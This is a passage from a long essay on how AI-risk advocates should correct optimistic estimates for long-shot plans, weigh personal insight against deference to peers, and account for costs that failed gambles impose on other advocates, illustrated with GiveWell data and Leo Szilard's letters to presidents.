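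An estimate of how much good a plan will do has no review count, so Karnofsky uses the estimate's likely error instead. He starts from a prior, what one would have believed about the plan before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the corrected value is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate. Each is weighted by 1 divided by its variance, so a more precise estimate counts for more.

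He warns that cutting an estimate by a round percentage is rarely enough. One of his examples is a 2010 argument for a deworming charity. Its supporter took an estimate of $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained and, to be cautious, assumed that the charity wasted the 26% of its budget that didn't go on treatment programmes. That raised the cost by about a third, to a still excellent $4.60. GiveWell later found five errors in the spreadsheet behind the $3.40, and the corrected figure was about $326, nearly a hundred times the original.

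### The campaign's corrected estimate

Estimates for long shots can be wrong by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to shrink them on a scale of powers of ten, where 1 in 1,000,000 is −6 and 1 in 10,000 is −4.

Suppose similar plans have a median effect of 1 in 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. About two-thirds of them are then within a factor of three of the median, and nearly all are within a factor of about ten.

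The advocate's estimate is less precise than that. It multiplies four guesses, and if each is typically off by a factor of about three and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of ten.

- The variance of similar plans is 0.5² = 0.25, and the variance of the estimate's error is 1² = 1.
- The weight on the advocate's estimate is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to what is typical.
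- The corrected median is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−6) = −5.6, which is about 2.5 in a million.
- The remaining variance is (0.25 × 1) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, which is a spread of about 0.45 powers of ten.

An expected value calculation needs the mean, which is higher than the median because a plan ten times as good as the median raises the average much more than a plan a tenth as good lowers it. With a remaining variance of 0.2, the mean is about 1.7 times the median, or 4.3 in a million.

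The job's figure is 1 in a million, so the campaign's advantage falls from a hundredfold to about fourfold. In expected lives, the campaign drops from 800,000 to about 34,000, against 8,000 for the job. An advocate who had cautiously cut the first estimate by 90% would have got 10 in a million, still more than twice the figure from this calculation.

If the assumptions about similar plans are right, the advocate doesn't need to discount the estimate further for having chosen the campaign from a long list. Smith and Winkler showed that the optimizer's curse disappears when people compare corrected values instead of raw estimates.

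The correction so far covers only the benefits. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities, commented under Karnofsky's post that a bell curve in powers of ten goes wrong at the lower end because some projects do harm, and no power of ten is negative. The campaign described earlier might have a 1 in 50,000 chance (20 in a million) of causing a catastrophe. That was a modest deduction from the original benefit of 100 in a million, but with the corrected benefit of 4.3 in a million, it would make the campaign much worse than doing nothing.

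The advocate may have overestimated the harm for the same reason as the benefit, since a campaign that never gets a hearing can't put the statesperson off. If the harm stays at a fifth of the benefit, the net figure is about 3.4 in a million. But the advocate shouldn't assume the harm always shrinks with the benefit. A clumsy public appeal, for example, can do damage even if the campaign never gets a hearing.

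### Which plans are similar?

The calculation depends heavily on the comparison class, the set of plans that count as similar. This table changes one assumption at a time. Results are in chances per million, so the campaign beats the job when the mean is above 1.

| Assumption | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| As in the calculation above | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Similar plans vary by a full power of ten | 10 | 38 |
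| Similar plans vary by a quarter of a power of ten | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| The estimate is typically off by only half a power of ten | 10 | 14 |
| The estimate is typically off by two powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| The median similar plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance | 16 | 27 |
| The median similar plan has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance | 0.4 | 0.7 |

An advocate who compares the campaign with professional lobbying might accept the original median of 1 in 1 million. A sceptic might compare it with all the letters and visits that senior politicians receive from strangers, and think 1 in 10 million is generous. The job becomes the better choice once the median falls below about 1 in 6 million, but the arithmetic can't show which comparison is right.

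Karnofsky acknowledged this problem. A deworming charity might belong with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody has reliable averages for any of these. He preferred intuition informed by many comparison classes, but admitted that people can use this as an excuse to believe what they like.

A reader, David Barry, worked out how much the assumed spread among charities matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved, assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities, and calculated the typical charity's cost per life. It is about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10, and about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. He thought this spread was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which had both looked at the same $100 estimate.

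Ben-Haim also asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and his notes describe a method that doesn't need them. An advocate picks a result they would settle for, then prefers the plan that would still reach it with the largest error in its estimate, measured in that plan's typical errors. An advocate who would settle for matching the job could tolerate a campaign estimate that was too high by a factor of 100, which is two typical errors. But the estimate for the best-looking of ten equally good plans is already 1.54 typical errors too high on average, which would use up most of that margin.

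Karnofsky's stronger claim, that shrinkage defeats Pascal's mugging, also depends on the assumptions. Suppose a person's ordinary actions have an average value of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a mugger claims a value of X with an error about as large as X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so the bigger claim has the lower corrected value. This doesn't happen when estimates are corrected in powers of ten with a fixed error. If the advocate's first estimate had been 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the corrected figure would have been about 1.6 times higher. Anyone who shrinks estimates this way should therefore ask whether a more extravagant estimate is also less reliable.

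The correction is still needed, because using the raw estimate means assuming that it contains no error. An advocate with real private knowledge of the statesperson may have reason to shrink the estimate less, but that is a claim about the evidence, and other people can question it.

### How often high-risk grants succeed

The best basis for a comparison class would be how earlier long shots turned out, but there is little data on this, even for the large foundations that have made risky grants for decades.

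Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed to measure how many successes hits-based giving produces. He worried that a funder with poor judgement who backed many risky projects would in effect be giving at random, and that the famous successes reflected survivorship bias. One of his ideas was to take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up their successes and divide by everything they spent. He offered $1,500 for an answer, later raised to $2,000. In August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible in that form, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

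Coefficient Giving is more open than most funders, but it hasn't published a success rate for its risky grants either. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* summarises its "biggest wins", which include more than 100,000 lives saved by global health grants. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the losses. Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, reflected on more than $4 billion of grants in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, naming some regrets as well as successes but giving no rate. He once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, and now thinks there are good ones in between too, including policy advocacy.

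The Long-Term Future Fund made unusually speculative grants in late 2018 and early 2019. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers 23 of them, worth about $800,000 in total. The reviewer, who worked alone from quick online searches, judged that six had done better than expected, five had done as well as expected, three had fallen short of hopes and three had failed. The other six, which had received 36% of the money, had too little public information to judge. The share that at least met expectations was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six turned out.

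Meeting a funder's expectations is much easier than reducing the risk of a catastrophe. One of the grants that beat expectations went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos' average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but the reviewer noted that nobody knew whether they were producing researchers or changing society.

Funders have better data on their own forecasts. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their grants. The staff were reasonably accurate overall, but events they had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. Events they had given an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. GiveWell (2024), in *Making Predictions about Our Grants*, found something similar in 198 of its own forecasts,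 where events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time.

About half of all Open Philanthropy's scored predictions came true, so when its staff made an extreme forecast by mistake, the truth was usually closer to the middle. This is shrinkage again, toward a typical value of about 50%. Campaigns to win over a world leader typically fail, so mistakes in estimating their chances should mostly be overestimates. Open Philanthropy's results are therefore weak evidence that people underrate long shots like these. The staff also chose what to predict and usually scored their own predictions, which may have made their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

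Forecasts decades ahead would be closer to what the advocate needs, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that such forecasts have often been too vague to check for accuracy. The advocate therefore has no record to confirm that similar plans have a median effect of 1 in 1,000,000, or that the first estimate is off by a factor of 10 rather than 100.

### Testing a long shot in stages

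An advocate who can't look up the odds can still learn about them by starting with the informative step that takes the least time and money, and deciding beforehand which result will end the project.

The easiest way to learn more about the campaign's chances is to try to get a serious hearing. Suppose, as before, that the advocate tries for three months and takes the policy job if no hearing comes. With the corrected estimate, the total is about 5.1 in a million, with 4.3 from the campaign and 0.79 from the job. Being able to stop is worth about 6,300 lives in expectation.

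Being able to stop also makes the decision less sensitive to the comparison class. Trying for a hearing always takes three months away from the job, and one time in ten it takes the other 21 months as well. On average, this gives up 0.21 in a million of the job's chance of success, so the attempt is worthwhile if the campaign's chance is better than about 1 in 4.7 million. Without the option to stop, it would have to be better than 1 in 1 million. In the sceptic's class, the median plan has a 1 in 10 million chance and the campaign's corrected mean is 0.7 in a million. Committing to the campaign for two years would then be worse than the job, but trying for three months and doing the job if there is no hearing would give a total of about 1.5 in a million.

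The deadline shouldn't be too strict, though, and better plans should get more time. If a three-month deadline cut off one in five of the campaigns that would eventually get a hearing, then for a campaign worth 4.3, the lost chances would cancel the gain from stopping. At the sceptic's value of 0.7, the strict deadline would still be well worth having.

When a plan can be tested in several ways, the tests that are quick and likely to end the project should come early. Suppose the advocate could also spend six months finding out whether any government would consider a draft treaty, with a 50% chance that none would. Seeking the hearing first takes 3 months plus a 10% chance of another 6, an average of 3.6 months. Starting with the governments takes 6 months plus a 50% chance of another 3, an average of 7.5 months.

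Before they begin, advocates should write down what result would make them stop, because after three months of effort almost any reply can look like progress. The rule should be specific, for example that the campaign ends unless the statesperson or their chief of staff has spent half an hour discussing the treaty by 31 March, and that a polite letter doesn't count. On its prediction form, Open Philanthropy asks staff for a probability, a specific outcome and preferably an exact date, and they typically score the prediction when they consider renewing the grant. Since people are tempted to judge their own projects generously, advocates could ask a sceptical colleague to do the scoring.

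The result also has to be available on the date set for scoring the forecast. In January 2022 GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its best estimate in April 2023 would show a safe water programme reaching a certain level of cost-effectiveness. By then it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. GiveWell also found that it and the groups it funds were often too optimistic about timelines, which is another reason to allow extra time when setting a deadline.

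Funders can stage their grants in the same way. In the Long-Term Future Fund review, people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better, and the reviewer suggested starting a project unpaid and getting funding after showing they could do it. That would shut out anyone who can't afford to work for nothing, so a small first grant may be fairer. Coefficient Giving took a similar approach with groups that encourage effective donations. It funded ten in a first round, found that most were meeting or beating their forecasts, and used the results to help decide which should get renewable support. Treaty advocates have no measure like the money these groups raise, which can be counted within a year.

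That limits how much staging can help the campaign. In three months the campaign can find out whether it will get a hearing, but it will learn much less about whether the statesperson will agree or a treaty will follow. If there is a treaty and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to observe whether the treaty prevented one or none was coming.

But a hearing would multiply the campaign's corrected chance by ten, to about 43 in a million, so the advocate should then be much slower to stop. If the statesperson still hasn't agreed nine months after the hearing, with a year left, going back to the job for that year would add only 0.5 in a million. A rule to stop at nine months would therefore do more harm than good if more than about 1 in 100 eventual agreements would come in that last year.

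## When personal insight justifies an unlikely plan

The corrected estimate for the campaign, 4.3 in a million, assumes the advocate is a typical person trying a typical plan. An advocate with personal insight, meaning knowledge, skill or access that others judging the plan lack, should expect to do better than the comparison class. But people also call plain confidence "insight", and confidence is just as common among those whose plans fail.

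### Four things that people call insight

Access is the ability to get a particular person to listen. An advocate who used to work for the statesperson is more likely to get a serious hearing than a stranger. Access is also the easiest kind of insight to check, because an outsider can ask about past meetings, returned calls and whether anyone has offered a date for a new meeting. But access only helps the advocate get a hearing, and the statesperson may still refuse the request.

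A rare skill is being able to do something few others can, such as explaining to a head of government how inspectors could count AI chips. The evidence that someone has such a skill is their past work of similar difficulty, including failed attempts. If they have no such record, an outsider can set up a trial, for example a practice briefing for two retired diplomats. Skills often don't carry over between fields, so a brilliant AI researcher may be bad at persuading politicians.

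Private information can change an estimate a great deal because other people's estimates don't account for it. Suppose the statesperson has told a few friends that she wants to spend her last years in public life on an AI treaty. An outsider can check this by talking to one of the friends. If the advocate has promised not to repeat it, one trusted person who knows the statesperson can at least judge whether it sounds right. But private information is often less exclusive than it feels, since politicians tell many visitors that they care about the visitor's cause.

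An advocate who thinks others have misread the same evidence is not offering a new fact. That conviction counts as evidence only if the advocate has usually been right in such disputes before, and outsiders can check this only if the advocate wrote down predictions at the time.

Sometimes a quick test can replace the missing track record. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how people warned ControlAI about the risks of talking to politicians about extinction and advised it to focus on current issues. The group cold-emailed politicians anyway and has since won support from British lawmakers, which shows that the advisers were wrong about whether lawmakers would listen.

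Convictions can also come from a sense of duty. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore admits that she sometimes feels that saving the world is her job and must therefore be within her power, which she calls "a delusion of omnipotence". Feeling obliged to win over the statesperson does not make an advocate more likely to succeed.

### The case for trusting your own judgement

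Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about when a person can expect to do unusually well at something. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses an old joke in which one economist sees a $20 bill on the street and another says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky asked 20 young people whether they had ever found one, and five had, so a bill on a quiet street is worth picking up. But a bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, since thousands of people could have taken it.

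Whether personal insight justifies an unlikely plan depends largely on whether other people had both the ability and a reason to act. Thousands of skilled people compete in the market for large companies' shares. They soon find out whether they were right, and anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky doesn't think he could beat that market, but he did think he could recognise a mistake by the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could overrule them or make money by knowing better, so the mistake could last for years after people had noticed it.

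Less than a month after a friend challenged Yudkowsky on this, the bank's new leadership set out to double the money supply. Japan's economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%. This is only weak support for his method, because short-term growth has many possible causes, and Japan's growth stalled the next year after a rise in sales tax. Yudkowsky had also chosen which economists to believe rather than finding the mistake himself, and some of the bank's critics had Nobel prizes. He admits failures too, including endorsing a theory of obesity that he now thinks was badly wrong and losing money to the same friend by underestimating how fast AI would improve.

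The argument is stronger for AI safety itself. Before 2015, many people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on aligning it with human goals. The lack of academic research on alignment was poor evidence that it wasn't worth studying, because grant-makers lost no income by ignoring the problem.

Knowing why others have left an opportunity open doesn't mean you can take it. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky distinguishes opportunities that somebody could exploit from those you could exploit yourself. Political leaders may neglect AI treaties because sponsoring one wins few votes. A former foreign minister might be able to change that, but a stranger who understood the problem equally well would have trouble getting a meeting.

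The investor Peter Thiel makes a broader case in his book *Zero to One* (2014), which *Thiel on secrets and indefiniteness* excerpts at length. By a secret he means an important truth that people could discover but that few believe. He gives four reasons why people have stopped looking for secrets:

- Schools and universities reward small steps.
- People fear being wrong, and above all being "lonely and wrong".
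- The elites who are freest to explore are comfortable as they are.
- In a global market, everyone assumes that somebody cleverer would have found the secret already.

His examples include the early abolitionists, who knew that slavery was evil when most people around them didn't.

Thiel is right that such truths exist, but all his examples turned out to be true. His four reasons explain why a person might not look for a secret, but they don't distinguish someone who has found one from someone who only thinks so. One reader found the argument persuasive but hard to pin down. Another thought Thiel's claim that few people now take unorthodox ideas seriously was outdated, given how conspiracy theories spread on social media.

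### A licence to try

Yudkowsky (2017) defends one of his own long shots in *Hero Licensing*. He had written a very long Harry Potter fan fiction story in his spare time. By 2014 it had at least 15 million page views and more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.net.

The defence is an invented dialogue set in 2010, in which Yudkowsky's younger self gives this level of success a 10% chance. Pat Modesto, a critic who knows the fan community well, thinks 0.1% would be generous. Pat assumes that 90% of the stories are bad and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals. If Yudkowsky could reach the top tenth of those, he would have a 1 in 500 chance of being the best. Pat then allows for better stories on other websites and arrives at about 1 in 1,000.

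The younger Yudkowsky thinks the number of rivals matters little once you have looked at their work. He has read the best-regarded stories and thinks he can see how to do better. Pat then asks what he has done to deserve such confidence, since he has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, can't name any of the community's awards and hasn't consulted any of its leading authors. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", which roughly means asking people to prove they have enough status to attempt something. He thinks people who make this demand are defending a social hierarchy and mistake that for estimating a probability.

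Pat's best objection is about evidence rather than status. Yudkowsky says he can't fully explain his confidence because it depends on a book he hasn't written yet. Pat answers that inventors of crackpot physics theories say the same, and that "valid evidence should be communicable between people". This is too strict as a rule for every stage of a project, since nobody can show a critic an unwritten book. But a writer can later show a critic the first three chapters, and an advocate can show a colleague a chief of staff's reply. Someone who still has nothing to show after months of work is in a much weaker position.

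We can't tell from the dialogue who was right about the odds, because Yudkowsky wrote most of it in 2014, when he knew the book had succeeded, and he chose both the 10% and the 0.1% afterwards. He says himself that predictions made in advance have a special authority, because hindsight distorts people's memories of what they expected, and this applies to his own example. Selection is also a problem. If 1,000 confident authors each had Pat's 1 in 1,000 chance, about one would probably succeed and could write a similar dialogue, and we would never hear from the others.

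People also make the opposite mistake. One reader realised he had never asked how likely his creative ideas were to succeed, because he hadn't felt allowed to. When he finally did, he decided he had been foolish to put them off for so long.

### The case for deference

The simplest argument for deference is the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, ignoring the details of this one. If few strangers have ever persuaded a statesperson to sponsor a treaty, the advocate probably won't either. Advocates' confidence in their own ability is little help in deciding whether they are an exception. In the best-known study of how people rate themselves, people who scored in the bottom half on a test thought on average that they had beaten about 60% of the others, while those in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%.

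The software developer Hal Finney went further and adopted the majority opinion on most questions unless he had very good reasons not to. He argued that most people would be right more often if they did the same. That is plausible for questions that many people have thought about independently. But the majority opinion is useful only because some people form their own opinions, and hardly anyone has an opinion on whether this statesperson would sponsor an AI treaty.

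Philosophers have studied the narrower question of what to do when someone just as well placed to judge disagrees with you. Kelly (2006) defines epistemic peers on a question as people who have seen the same evidence and arguments and are equal in general virtues such as intelligence and thoroughness.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues for the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. If two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won, neither has reason to trust their own eyes more, so both should suspend judgement. David Christensen, who is sympathetic to splitting the difference, gives a similar example in which two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Both are usually right, so each should be much less confident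 until they have checked.

Elga supports the view by describing what would happen without it. Suppose you and your friend disagree about a hundred races, and each time you conclude that she probably made the mistake. You would end up believing that she is a much worse judge than you, though nobody had checked a result. It would be absurd to conclude that you are the better judge just because she disagrees with you.

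In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly defends a rival to the Equal Weight View, which he calls the Total Evidence View. He holds that what you should believe depends on all the evidence, including the evidence you and your peer were arguing about. If that evidence supports your conclusion and your peer has misread it, you may be entitled to give your own opinion extra weight. Kelly may be right about which belief is justified, but both people usually think they read the evidence correctly, so his view gives them little help in finding out who did. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still thinks that something close to equal weight must be right.

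The equal weight view can also undermine itself. As Weatherson points out, some able philosophers reject it. Anyone who gave their opinions equal weight would have to become less confident in the view. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a view which always recommends giving ground is incoherent. He now recommends giving ground on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement.

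An advocate who gives an equally informed colleague's estimate the same weight as their own still has to decide how to average the two. Suppose the advocate puts the campaign's chance of success at 1 in 10,000 and the colleague puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean is about 50 in a million, five times the geometric mean of 10 in a million.

### When the advocate should defer

The debate about peers assumes that both sides have the same evidence. When an advocate has access or private information, that assumption doesn't yet hold, because the colleague's estimate doesn't account for what the advocate knows. Bogardus (2009) distinguishes between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance, and an advocate who heard the statesperson ask for a draft treaty has direct acquaintance. The advocate should first tell the colleague. If the colleague hears everything and still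 disagrees, they are much closer to being peers, and the advocate has a reason to revise their estimate toward the colleague's. Someone who has only a conviction that others are wrong has no evidence to share, so the case for deference applies to them in full.

Few colleagues are exact peers, and Elga extends his view to people who are better or worse judges. On his view, your confidence that each person is right should match how likely you would have thought they were to be right before you looked at this dispute. If the advocate and the colleague have disagreed ten times about whether a politician would agree to a meeting, and the colleague was right seven times, the advocate should now think there is about a 70% chance that the colleague is right again.

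Critics object that equal weight would make people suspend judgement on almost every interesting question, since clever friends disagree about nearly all of them. Elga replies that in large disputes people disagree about so many connected things that they have no neutral reason to see each other as peers. In the dispute over AI risk, for example, someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will probably also disagree with the advocate about how AI systems work, which experts to trust and what a treaty would cost. Elga's reply lets the advocate keep a view about the danger, but it lets everyone on the other side keep theirs too. Narrow questions, such as whether the chief of staff will reply, don't involve so many connected disagreements. The advocate should defer most on these, because people who deal with politicians' offices have a track record of answering them.

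Deferring also requires judgement about whom to follow. A commenter under *The problem of graceful deference*, a post about relying on others' opinions within AI safety, listed strategic errors by one thinker in the field, including his belief that a small team could win the race to build advanced AI while also doing the work to make it safe. People who deferred to him would have shared that error, so their agreement would have been no evidence that he was right.

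### Questions that separate insight from wishful thinking

An advocate who claims an insight should be able to explain why nobody has already tried the plan. A good answer is specific, and other people can check it. For example, anyone can test "Nobody in the field has worked for this politician" by looking up her former staff. "Other advocates are too timid" is a bad answer because it would explain the neglect of any plan, good or bad. The advocate should also ask people who might know of earlier attempts, because failed approaches to politicians rarely become public.

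Critics can make up answers as well. Another character in *Hero Licensing*, Maude Stevens, can't accept that an outsider might have noticed a neglected problem in AI. She first says that plenty of researchers are already working on it. When that fails, she says that grant-makers have found it isn't a real problem, and then that they plan to deal with it later. She has no evidence for any of this. A critic who says that experienced diplomats must have a good reason for not approaching the statesperson should be able to say what the reason is, or name a diplomat who holds it.

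The advocate should also say what they expect to happen that critics don't, because the final result of a long shot is a poor test of who is right. Suppose an observer thinks Yudkowsky's 10% and Pat's 0.1% are equally likely to be the right odds for a project. If the project succeeds, the observer should be 99% sure that 10% was right. But it will almost certainly fail, and failure should lower the observer's confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to 47%. A person can therefore fail at long shots for decades without learning that they are overconfident.

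Predictions about early steps are much better tests. Suppose the advocate says there is a 60% chance of a serious hearing within three months, and a critic says 10%. An observer who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should be 86% confident in the advocate's figure if the hearing takes place and 31% confident if it doesn't. A record of predictions on ordinary questions also helps. *Hero Licensing* mentions a study in which 88% of participants were systematically overconfident. The younger Yudkowsky says that after practising, he tested himself on ten questions, giving a range for each that he was 90% sure contained the answer, and that nine of the ranges did. Ten questions is a small test, but most people who claim good judgement have not tested it at all.

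Finally, the insight should change the minds of informed people who hear it. The advocate can ask two people who know the statesperson's office to estimate the chance of a hearing, then explain the insight and ask again. If their estimates rise from 10% to 50%, the insight is probably important. If they call the plan inspiring but stay at 10%, they are being kind and haven't been persuaded. Friends who already want a treaty are the wrong people to ask, because they share the advocate's reasons for hope. One expert may keep the same estimate out of habit or to protect a reputation, but if several hear the full insight and none changes their estimate, the advocate should take that seriously.

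### What access is worth to the campaign

Suppose the advocate worked for the statesperson for four years and the chief of staff has offered an hour next month to discuss the treaty. The chance of a serious hearing then rises from 10% to 60%, allowing for the meeting being cancelled or granted only as a courtesy. The later steps stay the same, so the campaign's corrected value also rises sixfold, from 4.3 to about 26 in a million. That is roughly 200,000 lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 for the policy job.

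Now suppose the advocate has no history with the statesperson and no meeting, only a strong feeling that she would listen. The advocate still writes down 60%, which makes the uncorrected estimate 6 in 10,000. But the 60% is now another guess, and it needs the same correction as the others.

- On the scale of powers of ten, 6 in 10,000 is about −3.22.
- The corrected median is 0.2 × (−3.22) + 0.8 × (−6) = −5.44, or about 3.6 in a million.
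- The mean is about 1.7 times the median, or 6 in a million.

The feeling has raised the estimate by about 40%, while the appointment raised it by 500%.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in how much more often they appear when a hearing is coming. To raise a 10% chance to 60%, the evidence has to be 13.5 times as common among people who will get a hearing as among people who won't. An appointment with the chief of staff might well meet that standard, but confidence doesn't. If 80% of those who will get a hearing feel sure of it beforehand, and so do 50% of those who won't, feeling sure raises the chance from 10% to only about 15%. That puts the campaign at about 6.4 in a million, close to the other result.

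The job has a 1 in 1 million chance in both comparisons. With the original comparison class, the campaign beats the job whether the evidence is strong or weak. With the sceptic's class, in which the median plan has a 1 in 10 million chance, the campaign beats the job only if the evidence is good enough.

| Chance of the median similar plan | No special access | A feeling of access | Proven access |
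|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 26 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 4.1 |

*Campaign's corrected value, in chances per million*

The sixfold increase is right only if similar plans usually have about a 10% chance of a hearing. If the advocate has compared the campaign with the work of professional lobbyists, who get most of the meetings they ask for, the comparison already includes good access, and multiplying by six would count it twice. Access also makes it easier to do damage, because a statesperson who listens can turn against the whole idea. If the harm stays at a fifth of the benefit, the net figure is about 20 in a million. And if many people each trust their own insight about the same statesperson, the most overconfident of them may act first.

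### Leo Szilard's two attempts

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard twice tried to reach an American president about the atomic bomb. Both times he had real insight, but into different parts of the task.

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release more than one new neutron, each of those could break up another atom, and the energy would multiply. Leading physicists thought useful atomic energy was a fantasy. Szilard was right about the principle but didn't know which element would work, and after five years of looking he had nearly given up. Then, in January 1939, he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. In March he and Walter Zinn found at Columbia University that splitting uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Other physicists got similar results that spring, so the measurement did not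 stay private for long. Szilard was unusual in concluding so early that Germany might build a bomb and that governments had to act.

Szilard had good access to Albert Einstein, an old friend with whom he had patented refrigerator designs. When Szilard visited him in July 1939, Einstein said he had never thought of a chain reaction, even though he was very well informed. He understood it as soon as Szilard explained it, and agreed to help.

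Szilard had no access to Franklin Roosevelt, so he looked for someone who did. He tried the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who never replied and soon afterwards spoke on the radio against American involvement in the war. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president personally, was a better choice. Sachs took the letter Einstein had signed, dated 2 August, to Roosevelt on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee.

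Szilard's insight did not extend to what governments would do next. The committee began by approving $6,000 for materials, and the United States committed itself to building a bomb only after British scientists reported in 1941 that one was practical. Historians disagree about how much the letter sped things up. Szilard also could not know how the German project was going, and it never came close to producing a weapon. Einstein later said he would not have signed the letter if he had known that.

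By 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent the use of the atomic bomb, which he had helped to develop. In March Einstein gave him another letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could meet him. Harry Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, one of the new president's closest advisers. Szilard argued that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with.

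In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition he had written, which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, did not pass it to the war secretary's office until 1 August. Truman was abroad and had already approved the use of the bomb. There is no sign that he saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

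Szilard knew the physics as well in 1945 as he had in 1939, and he was right to expect an arms race, although the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb. But he was no longer telling a president something new, because Truman's advisers knew what the bomb could do. In June, a committee of leading physicists that included Robert Oppenheimer had considered a demonstration without casualties and told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Szilard had also lost his route to the president and had no one like Sachs to provide another.

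Faster delivery would probably not have been enough. Szilard had already made the argument about the Soviet Union to Byrnes in person, and Byrnes had rejected it. By July Byrnes was secretary of state and was with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany.

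## Gambles whose costs fall on other advocates

Szilard's 1939 letter helped to start a project that affected millions of people he had never consulted. An AI risk advocate's gamble will rarely affect that many people, but when it fails, some of the harm usually falls on other advocates, who never agreed to the risk. The estimates for the campaign so far include damage to the treaty and to the advocate's own career, but not to other advocates' work.

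### What other advocates can lose

Most politicians and journalists can't tell one AI safety group from another, so advocates share a reputation even if they have never met. If a campaigner tells a minister that disaster will strike by spring and nothing happens, the minister will probably take the next advocate less seriously, however careful that person's claims are.

A failed approach can also make people less willing to meet other advocates. A statesperson who feels ambushed by one treaty advocate may refuse to meet others, and a company that has received threats will keep strangers away from its staff. The picnic between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI depended on people being willing to share a blanket with strangers.

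Some failures let opponents discredit the whole cause by linking peaceful groups to someone who shares their fears but not their methods. Others physically endanger people, including security guards, neighbours and children who have nothing to do with the dispute.

An advocate who takes a gamble has little incentive to count these losses. If 1,000 advocates share a reputation equally, each bears a thousandth of any damage to it, but an advocate whose plan succeeds gets most of the credit.

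### Harm that fades and harm that lasts

Most embarrassments fade as newspapers move on and staff who remember a bad meeting change jobs. But deaths in an attack and the publication of secret information can't be undone. Many harms fall in between. For example, a politician who has denounced an AI treaty on television could still change her mind, but she would have to do it in public.

How long the damage lasts can matter more than how bad it is at first. Suppose 1,000 advocates each do work as useful as the policy job, which averts 1 in a million over two years, so together they avert 500 in a million each year. Suppose the campaign has a 5% chance of ending in a public fiasco, for example because the advocate falsely tells a reporter that the statesperson has already agreed. The table shows the campaign's value, in chances per million, for different amounts of damage to the other advocates'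 work. The job is worth 1.

| Damage to the others' work | Total cost of the fiasco | Campaign, no special access | Campaign, proven access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 1% in the first year, halving every year | 10 | 3.8 | 25.5 |
| 10% in the first year, halving every year | 100 | −0.7 | 21 |
| 10% every year for 20 years | 1,000 | −46 | −24 |

If a fiasco loses 10 in a million, the campaign still comes out well ahead of the job. If it loses 100 in a million, the campaign's expected value is negative, because a 5% chance of that loss amounts to 5 in a million, which is more than the gain of 4.3 in a million. Proven access would make up for that, but not for damage that lasts 20 years.

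The campaign and the job are worth the same if a fiasco would cause a loss of about 1 in 15,000. Nobody can tell a 1% loss from a 10% loss in advance, so the advocate can't know whether the damage would be above or below that level. Reducing the chance of a fiasco is easier than estimating the damage. If a private approach through the chief of staff cut that chance from 5% to 1%, the campaign without special access would still be worth 3.3 in the third row.

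### The unilateralist's curse

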